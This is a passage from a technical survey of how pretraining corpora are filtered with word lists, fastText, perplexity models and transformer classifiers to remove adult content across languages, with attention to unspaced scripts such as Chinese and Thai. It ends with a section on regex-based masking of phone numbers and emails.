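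The list also removed documents in some dialects of English much more often than others. Dodge and colleagues estimated each document's dialect with a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. The list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

These rates may overstate the difference. The list includes a slur that some Black speakers use among themselves, and a page with that word is certain to be removed and more likely to be classed as African American English. A model trained on tweets might also misclassify other informal writing, including some pornography, as one of these dialects. African American English makes up 0.07% of the final documents in C4, and the removal rate implies that it made up only about 0.11% before the filter, so the list is not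 the main reason it is so rare.

Words for sexual orientation were the identity terms most strongly associated with removal. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or relationships. Most of the removals in this sample were correct by the filter's own standard, but the filter also removed ordinary writing about gay people, so models trained on C4 get less of it. Address lists have a similar bias, as the *Têtu* pages show.

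### The case for keeping word lists

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to build web corpora. They argue that a listed word can be harmless in context and that a text can be lewd or hateful without containing any listed word.

*No Language Left Behind* (2022), which describes NLLB, a translation model for 200 languages, argues for word lists because anyone can read one and find the word responsible for a removal, which is rarely possible with a trained classifier. It adds that a classifier needs many labelled examples, which few languages have. The paper also cites research showing that classifiers wrongly associate the language of some social groups with toxicity, so replacing the list with a classifier wouldn't necessarily fix the problem that Dodge and colleagues found.

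Both sides could be right, because most of the harm in C4 comes from deleting every page that contains even one listed word. A developer could use the same list more cautiously, for instance by deleting a page only if it contains at least two different listed words, or by using the matches to choose pages for training a classifier.

NLLB's developers tested the effect of requiring a second word. They used a set of online comments in English, of which 13.8% were toxic, and translated them by machine into the other languages:

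| Language | Listed words needed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | one | 62.8% | 71.4% |
| English | two | 88.1% | 19.7% |
| French | one | 59.6% | 63.6% |
| French | two | 79.2% | 14.2% |
| Average of languages with good translations | one | 56.0% | 22.8% |
| Average of languages with good translations | two | 76.0% | 3.2% |

Requiring a second listed word makes the filter much more precise, but it then misses most of the toxic comments. This matters less for pornographic web pages, which are usually longer than these comments (all under 600 characters) and may well contain dozens of listed words. The program counts each listed word only once per line, however often it appears. This is sensible for web pages too, because a harmless article may repeat one listed word many times.

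The measured recall for other languages is probably too low, because machine translation can replace a vulgar word with a polite one that isn't on the list. Precision would be much lower on most web text, because less of it is toxic. If only 1% of the English comments had been toxic, the precision of the one-word rule would have been about 10%, because it flagged 6.6% of the harmless ones.

### Substring matching and word matching

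In English, a program can compare whole words, so "sex" doesn't match "Essex". In a language written without spaces, the developer has to choose between substring matching, which looks for the listed string anywhere in the text, and word matching, which runs a segmenter first and then compares whole words.

Suppose that a list contains 性交 ("sexual intercourse"), 毛片 (slang for a pornographic film) and หี (a vulgar Thai word for the vulva), and that the segmenter's dictionary doesn't include 毛片:

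| Text | Meaning | Words | Substring matching | Word matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 一次性交付 | one-off delivery | 一次性 / 交付 | wrongly flags 性交 | passes |
| 综合性交通枢纽 | integrated transport hub | 综合性 / 交通 / 枢纽 | wrongly flags 性交 | passes |
| หีบบัตรเลือกตั้ง | ballot box | หีบ / บัตร / เลือกตั้ง | wrongly flags หี | passes |
| 羽毛片 | pieces of feather | 羽毛 / 片 | wrongly flags 毛片 | passes |
| 免费毛片 | free porn films | 免费 / 毛 / 片 | flags 毛片 | misses it |

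The collision in the first two rows is common in Chinese. The character 性 can mean "sex", but it is also a suffix like "-al" or "-ity" in English, and 交 begins ordinary words for traffic, trade and exchange. A substring filter would therefore delete contracts, transport news and government plans. In Thai, the vulgar word is inside a single word, หีบ ("box"), like "ass" in "bass". Because หีบ is also used for ballot boxes, a filter with that entry could delete much of the reporting on an election.

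Word matching avoids all four of these mistakes but misses the real pornography in the last row. The characters 毛 ("hair") and 片 ("slice" or "film") have ordinary meanings on their own, so neither can go on the list. A spammer can cause the same failure by putting a full stop or a space in the middle of a word.

One partial fix is to add the listed words to the segmenter's dictionary. With a segmenter that chooses the split with the highest product of word probabilities, the new word needs a probability too. Suppose that 毛 has a probability of 1 in 10,000, 片 has 1 in 1,000, and 羽 and 羽毛 (both "feather") have 1 in 100,000 each. There are then two conditions:

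- To find the slang in 免费毛片, the probability of 毛片 must be higher than P(毛) × P(片), which is 1 in 10 million.
- To leave 羽毛片 alone, P(羽) × P(毛片) must be lower than P(羽毛) × P(片), so the probability of 毛片 must be below 1 in 1,000.

Any value between these limits works, so the developer doesn't have to choose it very carefully. The numbers are invented, but the range should usually be wide because the wrong split of the innocent phrase also needs an uncommon word like 羽. This only helps with slang the developer already knows, and the segmenter can still make other mistakes.

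The alternative is to keep substring matching and add exceptions, such as deleting หีบ from a copy of the text before the search. This is practical in Thai if only a few common words contain the listed string. 性交 would need too many exceptions, because thousands of Chinese words can end in 性 and many can begin with 交.

### Matching pieces of words

NLLB's developers made word lists for 200 languages. Professional translators started from an English list and could suggest about forty items of their own. The developers asked them to replace ambiguous words with short, clearer phrases. The median list has 143 entries, but the lists range from 36 to 6,078. Languages with many word endings need more entries, so the Czech list has 2,534. An entry matches only if it has a space or the edge of the line on each side.

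That test can't work without spaces. For Chinese, Burmese, Korean, Assamese and Oriya, the developers instead used SentencePiece, Kudo and Richardson's tokenizer. The program uses it to split both the sentence and the listed words into pieces before comparing them. This needs no dictionary, but the pieces were chosen because they were useful for representing the training text, and they often aren't words.

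A tokenizer may split a listed word differently inside a sentence than on its own. In its usual form, SentencePiece splits the whole text in the way that gives the highest product of piece probabilities. If a break falls at each edge of the listed word, the word is split just as it would be alone, but a piece can also run across an edge. In 一次性交付, the tokenizer will probably produce 一次性 and 交付, so 性交 correctly doesn't match. In 高清毛片 ("high-definition porn"), it might produce all four characters as one piece if the phrase was common in its training text. The entry 毛片 then doesn't match, even though the filter should catch the page.

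By default, SentencePiece adds a space at the start of a text. When a listed word is tokenized on its own, its first piece may therefore include a space that is missing when the word occurs in the middle of a Chinese sentence, and the two pieces will not match in a simple comparison.

In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022), Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues used NLLB's lists to look for offensive words that a translation model had added to harmless sentences. They dropped 27 languages because they couldn't separate the words reliably, and they report that applying SentencePiece to both the sentences and the lists didn't solve the problem. The 27 include Thai, Lao, Khmer and Burmese, and also Assamese and Oriya, although NLLB's developers had used SentencePiece for those two. They also dropped Korean and Japanese for other technical reasons, so Mandarin was the only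 major unspaced language left in the test.

Hindi, Tamil and several other languages with spaces are also among the 27. This may be because the researchers split the text at "non-word characters". Some software counts the vowel signs of these scripts as non-word characters, which would cut ordinary words into fragments. If so, a developer could fix this part of the problem in the software, without a segmenter.

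### Why the lists worked better on Chinese web pages

For the remaining languages, the researchers translated 472,991 English sentences and searched the translations for listed words. Native speakers of seven languages then checked every match. One of 898 matches was wrong in French, none of 1,827 in Spanish, and 29 of 49 (59.2%) in Simplified Chinese. With only 49 matches, the Chinese rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 72%.

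Missing spaces may not be the main reason for the Chinese errors. Persian is written with spaces, yet 35.8% of its 1,192 matches were wrong. Costa-jussà and colleagues attribute the errors to words that are offensive in some contexts and harmless in others.

They also looked for offensive sentences that the lists had missed and found none among 280 in Simplified Chinese. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the readers were told to count only other forms of listed words, such as a missing plural. Chinese words hardly change their form, so the readers could find almost nothing to count, and they had to ignore slang that wasn't on the list.

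Kudugunta and colleagues tried NLLB's lists on the translated sentence pairs they had collected alongside MADLAD-400, removing a pair if only one side contained a listed word. The filter flagged more than 3% of the data in 40 languages, including English, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Burmese. The removed text included a lot of real pornography in Chinese and Korean, but in most of the other languages the matches were harmless words spelled like offensive ones. Some lists caught translations of the Qur'an because they included words like "mercy" and "purity". The researchers concluded that the lists were unusable for their purposes in most cases.

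The two Chinese results don't necessarily conflict, because precision depends on how common the unwanted text is. Costa-jussà and colleagues searched translations of harmless sentences, while Kudugunta and colleagues used data that contained a lot of pornography. A developer should therefore test a list on text from the crawl itself.

### MADLAD-400's Chinese phrases

Kudugunta and colleagues also found a lot of pornography in the Chinese part of MADLAD-400 after asking a native speaker to check the text. They read through the data, listed strings likely to appear on pornographic pages, and deleted every document that contained one.

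Many of the entries are names of sites and brands in Latin letters and digits. Others are whole advertising phrases, like 日本毛片免费视频观看 ("watch free Japanese porn videos"). An ordinary page is very unlikely to contain a ten-character advertising phrase, so the filter can use substring matching without a segmenter and still find 毛片. Even a small change in the wording prevents a match, but spam pages often contain many such phrases, and the filter only has to find one.

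The list removed 17% of the documents but reduced the file size by 56%. If the average document before filtering has a size of 1, the average sizes are:

- removed documents: 0.56 ÷ 0.17 = 3.29
- remaining documents: 0.44 ÷ 0.83 = 0.53

The removed documents were therefore about six times as large on average (3.29 ÷ 0.53 = 6.2), nearly twice the ratio for C4's word list. In both cases, longer pages have more chances to match, but innocent prose rarely contains these advertising phrases, so chance explains less of the difference here. It seems more likely that the spam pages were very long, perhaps because they listed thousands of video titles.

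This makes document counts misleading for Chinese. A model trains on tokens, so a developer who reported that 17% of the pages were pornographic would greatly understate the pornographic share of the training text. In the table of corpus sizes, all the cleaning steps together reduced the Chinese text from 333 billion to 142 billion characters, a fall of 57%, so the phrase list seems to account for nearly all of the text removed. The number of documents fell by 32%, so the other steps mostly deleted short ones.

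Kudugunta and colleagues don't report how many of the removed documents were really pornographic, and some of the shorter entries look as if they could match harmless pages. The entry 一本道 is a Japanese pornography brand, but the same three characters begin the phrase 一本道教经典 ("a Taoist classic"), whose words are 一 / 本 / 道教 / 经典. The list also includes "xoxo", a friendly way to sign off a message, and "ae86", which is also the model code of a Toyota popular with car enthusiasts, so a filter that ignores capitals would delete pages about the car.

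The list's Chinese phrases are also in simplified characters, although the researchers' notes describe the Chinese text as a mixture of simplified and traditional. For example, the list includes 高清毛片在线看 ("watch HD porn online"), which would not match the traditional form, 高清毛片在線看, because one character is different.

### Yuan 1.0's two kinds of sensitive words

In *Yuan 1.0*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) used a much longer list of 9,759 "sensitive words" to build a Chinese corpus of about 5 TB for a model with 245 billion parameters. They divided the words into two categories, black and blue. If an article contained a black word, they removed the whole article. If it contained only blue words, they removed just the paragraphs where those words appeared.

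The second category, blue, limits how much text a mistake removes. Suppose a 20-paragraph article about transport contains 综合性交通枢纽 once and the program uses substring matching. If 性交 is in the black category, the program deletes the whole article, but if it is in the blue category, the corpus keeps 19 of the 20 paragraphs, though the reader may notice a gap. The blue category also works well for a long forum thread with one pornographic comment, whereas filtering with either C4's list or MADLAD-400's would delete the whole thread.

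The method depends on reliable paragraph breaks. In Thai, where line breaks on web pages often don't correspond to paragraphs, the program could delete half a sentence or most of an article. The method also leaves too much of a pornographic page in the corpus when the page's only listed words are in the blue category, because it removes only the paragraphs that contain those words. A developer could add a rule that removes the whole page once several of its paragraphs have matched.

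Wu and colleagues list the conversion of traditional to simplified characters before the word filter, so one entry in the word list covers both forms. They list the removal of invisible characters after the filter. If the steps ran in that order, a spammer could hide a listed word by putting an invisible character in the middle of it, so removing these characters before filtering would be safer.

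It is hard to judge how well the list worked. The Common Crawl text shrank from 12,200 GB after the check for Chinese to 4,200 GB at the end. A classifier for low-quality text and advertising removed about 2 TB from the whole collection, but the paper doesn't show how much of the remaining loss came from the word list and how much from the other steps. It also doesn't specify whether the program matched substrings or words, which matters a great deal for a list of nearly 10,000 entries.

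### Blocking whole sites by their words

Okazaki and colleagues combined the two kinds of list. They blocked a whole Japanese site if the share of its pages containing a banned expression was above 0.005, which presumably means 0.5%. They also blocked a site if the share of its pages containing the name of a dating site was above 0.001.

Counting matches by site makes up for some of the weaknesses of word lists. If a site has 10,000 pages and 300 of them contain a banned expression, the filter removes all 10,000, including those that use slang missing from the list. A newspaper site of the same size with 20 accidental matches stays in the corpus in full. The method can also find new adult sites before UT1 includes them.

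Small sites are easily blocked by mistake. On a site with fewer than 200 pages, one page with a banned expression exceeds the 0.5% limit, so a single accidental match blocks the whole site. For the names of dating sites, one match is enough to block any site with fewer than 1,000 pages. This would be a serious problem in Chinese if the program used substring matching, because a small company could have its entire website blocked over one page that offers "one-off delivery". Requiring a minimum number of matching pages, such as five, would avoid most of these cases.

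Okazaki and colleagues set the thresholds by hand and favoured recall over precision to reduce harmful behaviour in the trained models. They acknowledge that the resulting list includes many harmless sites, so the 7% of pages this step removed isn't an estimate of how much was pornographic. The list also blocked Wikipedia, which they planned to add from a separate source, and the large Japanese forum 5ch.

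## Removing adult pages with trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples how strongly each part of a page suggests pornography, then combines the evidence, whereas a word list treats a match the same way whatever surrounds it. If 性交 ("sexual intercourse") appears by chance inside 综合性交通枢纽 ("integrated transport hub"), nearby words about roads and stations can outweigh the match in the classifier's score.

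The fastest classifiers need little more computation than checking a page against a word list, while transformers can take hundreds of times as long. Both kinds of classifier depend on good training labels.

### How fastText classifies a page

fastText is a classifier from Facebook's research lab. Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, trained it on more than a billion words in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor. It classifies a page like this:

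1. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each word.
2. It averages the vectors.
3. It multiplies the average by a set of learned weights, which gives one score per label, such as "adult" and "ordinary".
4. It converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Because steps 2 and 3 only average and multiply, the result is the same as giving each word a fixed score and averaging those scores over the page. fastText is therefore much like a word list in which every word has a learned weight, positive or negative. Suppose that strongly sexual words score +6 and all others −1. With two labels, the probability that a page is adult is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s), where s is the average score:

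| Page | Average score | Probability of "adult" |
|---|---|---|
| Advert with 3 sexual words and 7 others | 1.1 | 75% |
| The same advert with 20 harmless words added | −0.3 | 43% |
| Report of 1,000 words, one of them sexual | −0.99 | 27% |

C4's word list would delete the report, but fastText keeps it. A spammer can hide an advert from fastText by adding harmless text, as the second row shows. *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) points out that each word enters the average as many times as it occurs, so repetition also affects the result.

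The average ignores word order, so fastText can also learn vectors for runs of words. In Joulin and colleagues' sentiment tests, adding pairs of words raised accuracy by 1 to 4%. The software can add runs of characters as well, and these matter most for unspaced languages:

| What has a vector | Examples from 免费毛片 ("free porn films") | Does it need a segmenter? |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 免费, 毛片 | Yes |
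| Runs of words | 免费 + 毛片 | Yes |
| Runs of characters | 免费, 费毛, 毛片 | No |

fastText splits text at spaces, so it treats an unsegmented Chinese sentence as a single word that may never occur again. The character pairs inside it do occur again. This helps with both of the errors that word lists make in Chinese. The classifier can learn that 毛片 suggests pornography even if no segmenter knows the word, and that 羽毛 ("feather") suggests the opposite, so 羽毛片 ("pieces of feather") can pass.

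Segmentation still has some effect, because fastText takes runs of characters only from the text between two spaces. If a developer segments the text first, no run will cross a word boundary. A spammer who puts a space between 毛 and 片 also prevents fastText from taking the two characters as a pair.

### Mangosteen's adult and gambling classifiers

Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues trained two fastText classifiers for their Thai corpus, one to detect adult pages and one to detect gambling pages. They started from existing fastText word vectors, so the classifiers had some information about Thai before training on any labelled pages. Such vectors are most useful when the new text is split into words the same way as the text they were trained on.

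Most of the labels came from word lists. A page counted as adult or gambling if it contained at least three different words from the list for that subject. For gambling, the researchers added pages that a large language model had identified as promoting it. People then checked a random sample of the data.

A classifier trained this way can find pages the list misses, but only if their vocabulary overlaps with that of pages the list finds. Suppose a slang term is missing from the list and appears on 1,000 pornographic pages. If 900 of them also contain three listed words, the classifier learns that the term is a strong sign of pornography and can find the other 100. But if the term comes from a group of sites with their own slang, perhaps only 50 of the 1,000 pages contain three listed words. The other 950 may enter the training data as ordinary pages, and the classifier learns that the term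 is harmless.

This problem doesn't show up on a test set labeled from the same list, because those 950 pages count as correct when the classifier passes them. The language model's labels reduce the problem for gambling, since they don't depend on the list.

Deliberate misspellings cause a similar problem. Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues print examples of short, low-quality pages, including gambling spam that writes บาคาร่า ("baccarat") as บา คา ร่า. A word list misses this, but the classifier may still recognise the page from other words, such as those for "free credit". Deleting spaces between Thai characters before segmentation should help both methods.

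The content filters ran last, after the quality rules and deduplication:

| Source | Pages before (millions) | Pages after (millions) | Pages removed | Tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 26.0 | 25.1 | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| FineWeb2 | 17.9 | 17.1 | 4.5% | 6.5% |

These figures include the personal-information step, so they don't measure the two classifiers alone. They also don't show how much of the Thai web is pornography or gambling, because the 200-word minimum and a list of offensive Thai words had already removed many such pages. FineWeb2 lost a slightly larger share than the raw crawl, even though its text had also been filtered with Penedo and colleagues' rules, which don't target gambling.

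### Labels from web addresses

Web addresses can also provide labels without a segmenter. In *WanJuan-CC*, Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2024) describe training a pornography classifier based on BERT, an early transformer, for an English corpus. They took 100,000 pages from known pornographic sites and 100,000 from other sites, then checked the labels with an outside classification service. This left 60,000 pages, some of which they labelled by hand as a test set.

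This method counts a page from a pornographic site as adult whatever slang it uses, so it can catch pages that a word list would miss. It also makes mistakes, because address lists go out of date and include harmless sites. The second check should remove many of these mistakes, but it may also remove difficult examples that the classifier needs.

Jin and colleagues left words out of their blocklist if they were likely to delete too many good pages, and added the pornography classifier to catch adult pages the list missed. Together, the blocklist, the pornography classifier, a toxicity classifier and a list of 13 million domains removed 14.3% of the deduplicated pages.

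### Filters based on perplexity

An n-gram language model estimates the probability of each word from the few words before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number:

perplexity = (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives the four words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. A model choosing between four equally likely words each time would have the same perplexity.

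Earlier pipelines trained language models on Wikipedia and removed pages with high perplexity. In *Perplexed by Quality*, Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022) instead trained a model only on pages that OSCAR's address list had labelled as adult, so a low perplexity means that a page resembles pornography. They chose a threshold using a set of adult and ordinary texts, and flagged every page with perplexity below it.

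They tried this after ordinary classifiers had failed. The table below gives each filter's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and its results on 1 GB of English web text:

| Filter | Training text | F1 in tests | Share of web text flagged | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, a small transformer | Tweets | 91% | 78.7% | 23,529 |
| fastText | Tweets | 89% | 74.8% | 42 |
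| fastText | Adult web pages and harmless texts | 91% | 65.4% | 44 |
| Perplexity below 13.51 | Adult web pages | 99% | 1.01% | about 50 |

A filter that flags 65% of the web is useless, even if its F1 score is high. The third row is the most instructive because this classifier was trained on real adult pages. Its harmless examples came from sources like Wikipedia, YouTube subtitles and company emails, so it could do well in the test by learning to tell web pages from other kinds of text. It would then flag most web pages. Developers can avoid this by taking the harmless examples from the crawl too.

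The perplexity filter flagged a more believable share, but it isn't clear that it flagged the right pages. Jansen and colleagues also ran it on a file that they hadn't used for training, in which the address list had labelled 31 pages as adult. The filter found four of them. (The paper's table prints the 27 misses as false positives, the reverse of the usual meaning.)

The filter also flagged 1,225 other pages in that file. Jansen and colleagues regard these as harmful pages that the address list missed, and consider the total realistic because it fits an earlier audit. However, a realistic total does not show that the filter flagged the right pages.

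The F1 score of 99% is probably too high as well. Most of the adult test pages had a perplexity below 4.22, which is extremely low for a small n-gram model on new text. This suggests that many were near-copies of training pages, since advertising is often duplicated.

Jansen and colleagues tested the method only on English, though they call it independent of language. The software they used, KenLM, splits text into words at spaces, so a developer has to segment Chinese or Thai text first or put a space between all characters. Spacing out the characters is simpler but changes the perplexity scale. If words average 1.6 characters and the whole text has the same probability either way, a perplexity of 13.51 per word becomes 13.51^(1/1.6), or about 5.1 per character. The threshold therefore has to be set again for each language and each way of splitting the text.

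### Pairing a good model with a bad one

Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KenLM*, combined both approaches. They trained a "good" model on scientific papers and textbooks and a "bad" one on spam and tweets. They believed that they were the first to train KenLM on bad text, though Jansen and colleagues had done so three years earlier. Each page gets a combined score, and lower is better:

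score = 0.7 × z(good) − 0.3 × z(bad)

Here z is how many standard deviations the page's perplexity is above or below that model's average. Suppose a politely written casino advert and a news article both have a z of −0.5 on the good model, so the good model doesn't separate them. On the bad model, the advert has a z of −2 and the article +1. The advert's score is −0.35 + 0.6 = 0.25 and the article's is −0.35 − 0.3 = −0.65. The article ranks higher because lower scores are better.

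To test the pair, Kim and colleagues ranked 211 million English pages and kept the best 30%. They measured how many of the pages that a larger classifier had rated as educational were still there:

| Filter | Educational pages kept |
|---|---|
| Bad model alone | 34% |
| Good model alone | 71% |
| fastText, trained on the same text | 75% |
| Good and bad models together | 82% |

A random choice would keep 30%, so the bad model is almost useless alone, but it improves the good model a lot. Adding the second model raised the processing cost from $1.42 to $2.50.

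This test measures educational quality, so it is only indirect evidence about filtering pornography. The pair removed a real casino advert that the good model had passed. But when Kim and colleagues trained the bad model on hate speech and profanity instead, the pair kept only 73% of the educational pages. The researchers think the hate speech and profanity were too different from ordinary web pages, which resembles the problem with the tweets in Jansen's experiment.

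### Transformers and context

In fastText, a word has the same vector wherever it occurs. A transformer also starts with a fixed vector for each token, but every layer adjusts that vector according to the other tokens on the page. "Breast" can therefore have a different vector in an article on cancer screening than in an advert for pornography. A final layer turns the result into a probability for each label. The model uses its own tokenizer, so it doesn't need a word segmenter.

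*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) describes HarmFormer, a classifier that can separate pornography from other pages about sex. It covers five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities and self-harm. For each one, it labels the page as Safe, Topical or Toxic. Under sexual content, Topical includes clinical advice and relationship education, while Toxic includes graphic pornography. A developer can delete the Toxic pages and keep the Topical ones, which C4's word list often removed.

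HarmFormer was trained on about 250,000 web pages that GPT-4o, a large model from OpenAI, had labeled using detailed written instructions. For toxic sexual content, HarmFormer had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.88.

These scores measure agreement with GPT-4o, which also makes mistakes. Two human experts labelled 491 pages, of which only 41 belonged to the same category. On these pages, GPT-4o had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.87 for that category. If HarmFormer finds 88% of what GPT-4o finds, and GPT-4o finds 87% of what people find, HarmFormer could find as little as about 77% of what people find, plus any pages it catches that GPT-4o missed.

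HarmFormer works only in English, but Mendu and colleagues also tested XLM-RoBERTa, a transformer trained on many languages. Across all toxic content, XLM-RoBERTa had an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.83 for HarmFormer's underlying model when both read 512 tokens of each page. The multilingual model was therefore nearly as accurate in English, but we can't infer from this how well it would work in Thai.

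Increasing the input limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens raised the F1 to 0.85. Any fixed limit covers less text in some unspaced languages. At the rates Penedo and colleagues measured, 1,024 tokens hold about 670 to 780 English words but 210 to 575 Thai words, depending on the tokenizer. Pornographic comments below a long Thai article are therefore more likely to fall outside the text the model processes.

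Labels from a commercial model may also come with legal restrictions. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) did not use GPT or Claude models to build training data because the models' terms of use restrict using their output to develop competing models. They instead used the open model Qwen3-32B to label 450,000 pages for an educational-value classifier.

### What error rates mean for a million pages

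GPT-4o labelled 2.2% of Mendu and colleagues' Common Crawl sample as toxic sexual content. Take a million pages of which 2% are adult, and a classifier with 90% recall that wrongly flags 1% of good pages:

| | Adult | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 18,000 | 9,800 | 27,800 |
| Kept | 2,000 | 970,200 | 972,200 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier leaves 2,000 adult pages in the corpus, about 0.2% of what remains, and removes 9,800 good ones. Its precision is 65%, so more than a third of the pages it removes are good. In a test with equal numbers of adult and good pages, the same classifier would have a precision of 99%. HarmFormer's test set has a smaller share of Safe pages than the web does, so HarmFormer's precision on a raw crawl would be lower than 0.92.

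To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the classifier could wrongly remove at most 2,000 good pages, or about 0.2% of all good pages. Raising the threshold usually brings precision closer to 90% but lowers recall. If recall fell to 70%, 6,000 adult pages would remain.

A classifier's precision falls when earlier filters have already removed many of the adult pages. If an address list has removed 15,000 of 20,000 adult pages and no good ones, the classifier finds 4,500 of the remaining 5,000 but still removes 9,800 good pages, so its precision drops to 31%. That might be acceptable for English, where good pages are plentiful, but it is harder to justify for Lao or Khmer.

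### Classifiers that cover Chinese, Japanese and Thai

*Apertus* (2025) describes toxicity classifiers for nine languages, only one of which, Chinese, is written without spaces. The developers used XLM-RoBERTa to turn each page into a vector and trained a small network for each language on top of it. The Chinese training data include comments from SWSR, a collection built to study sexism on the social network Weibo. Sexist comments have little in common with pornographic spam, so this classifier may detect sexist comments better than it detects spam.

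The Apertus pipeline removes the 5% of pages with the highest scores in each language. This makes the amount of text lost predictable, but the right percentage depends on the language. If 2% of the pages are toxic, at least three-fifths of the removed pages are not toxic. If 10% are toxic, at least half of the toxic pages remain. MADLAD-400's phrase list alone removed 17% of its Chinese documents, so 5% could be far too low for an uncleaned Chinese crawl.

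NVIDIA has a ready-made multilingual classifier that sorts pages by subject. *MrBERT* (2026) lists the classifier's classes, which include "Adult" for sexual content, pornography and age-restricted material. Because this class covers more than pornography, a developer should check what else filtering on it would remove.

Much of the recent multilingual work measures quality rather than adult content. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes two such projects, FineWeb2-HQ, which covers 20 languages, and MuRating, which covers 17. These classifiers would probably give a low score to a page of pornographic keywords, but a well-written erotic story might pass.

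The evidence doesn't allow a direct comparison of lists and classifiers for Japanese. Okazaki and colleagues filtered adult sites with lists, and Liu and colleagues' classifier rates the educational value of English pages. Mangosteen tested content filters in Thai, but the resulting changes in the models' scores were small enough that they could be due to chance.

### When a classifier is worth its cost

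Filters based on fastText or perplexity are cheap to run. At Kim and colleagues' rates, scoring 24.5 billion pages with two n-gram models would cost about $290. Liu and colleagues ran a BERT-based classifier on the same number of pages in about a day and a half on 128 H200 chips, or roughly 4,600 chip-hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, that would cost about $14,000, nearly 50 times as much. A university group might not be able to afford this, though a large developer easily could.

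A small group can still use a transformer on part of the crawl. If fastText gives a doubtful score to 5% of the pages, running the transformer on only those pages takes a twentieth of the compute. Adult pages that score below the doubtful range never reach the transformer, so the range should extend well below the usual threshold. The group can also use the transformer to label a sample of the crawl, then train fastText on those labels.

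Labeling pages is usually harder than training the classifier, especially in smaller languages. A native speaker of Khmer or Burmese could write a list of advertising phrases in a day, but a classifier trained on pages labeled with that list might do little better than matching the phrases directly.

A classifier is most useful where the words on a blocklist have common innocent meanings or where spammers often change their wording. Both are true of Chinese. A developer could use a list of adult sites' addresses to label adult pages, choose ordinary pages from the same crawl, and train fastText on runs of characters without a segmenter. A native speaker would do best to start by reading the pages on which the classifier and the blocklist disagree.

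## Finding and masking personal information

When a page of good prose includes personal details, such as its author's email address and mobile number, most pipelines mask the details and keep the rest of the page. Deleting the whole page would waste the prose, but leaving the details in is risky because language models can repeat them word for word.

To find and mask personal information, a program has to identify exactly where each detail starts and ends. Many of the usual patterns use spaces to find those points, so they fail in Chinese, Japanese and Thai.

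### What corpora mask and what they leave

Most teams that build large corpora search them for email addresses and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on a network), and some also search for phone numbers. All three have fairly regular formats, so a program can find them with a regular expression, a pattern that describes a sequence of characters. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) count all three among the riskiest kinds of personal information because just one can often identify a person.

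Corpus builders usually leave names and postal addresses in place. Pattern matching can't distinguish a private person's name from a president's, and masking every name would ruin biographies, histories and news reports. Some tools can still mask names. NVIDIA's *PII Identification and Removal* documents a step in NeMo Curator that can target them as well as email addresses.

Users may expect a corpus to mask more personal information than it does. One user reported finding contact details in FineWeb, and Hugging Face (2024) replied that its code had already replaced the email addresses. The user's example, a notice in Indonesian, contained the placeholder email@example.com next to two unmasked phone numbers.

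Even a page with no names or numbers may not be anonymous. *Anonymous in Name Only* (Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) cites an estimate that postcode, birth date and sex together identify 87% of people in the United States.

### Building a phone-number pattern

Suppose that a developer wants to find US phone numbers. The simplest pattern is `\d{3}-\d{3}-\d{4}`, where `\d` means any digit and the number in curly brackets is how many of them there are. It finds 212-555-0142 but misses (212) 555-0142 and 212.555.0142. Making the brackets and separators optional solves that:

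`\(?\d{3}\)?[-. ]*\d{3}[-. ]?\d{4}`

But this pattern also matches any ten digits in a row, including the first ten digits of a 13-digit ISBN. Subramani and colleagues use a similar pattern in their R&R detectors (short for "regexes and rules"), but theirs requires white space before the number, `\s+`, and no digit after it, `(?!\d)`. Their program then rejects a match if:

- the 20 characters before it include a word such as "isbn", "patent", "serial" or "tracking"
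- letters make up less than 10% of the 50 characters before it, as in a table of figures
- its first three digits aren't a valid US or Canadian area code, or its next three can't begin a local number
- it is a well-known dummy number, such as 1234567890 or the first ten digits of pi

Here is how the rules would treat some invented examples:

| Text | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Call me on (212) 555-0142 | Flagged | Passes every rule |
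| ISBN 0306406152 | Rejected | "isbn" comes before it |
| Total 3471205586 | Rejected | A local number can't begin with 120 |
| Maximum 2147483647 | Rejected | A known dummy, the largest 32-bit integer |
| Sensor 6175550198 | Wrongly flagged | 617 is Boston's area code |
| In case of fire call 212-555-0142 | Wrongly rejected | "case" is on the list of words |

About a third of random ten-digit numbers would still pass the area-code rules, because the US and Canada use roughly 400 of the 1,000 possible area codes and eight out of ten three-digit combinations could begin a local number.

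The word list can also make the rules miss real numbers. One entry, " wo ", has a space on each side, which suggests that the program matches the other entries even inside longer words. If so, "pin" would match inside "shipping", and the filter would ignore a shop's phone number after "For shipping call".

### How often the detectors are right

Subramani and colleagues ran the detectors on the whole Pile, then checked 250 matches of each type by hand. From this sample they estimated how many of all the matches were real. Dividing that estimate by the number of matches gives the precision:

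| Type | Matches | Estimated real | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16,389,977 | 12,623,478 | 77% |
| IP addresses | 7,801,628 | 4,411,309 | 57% |
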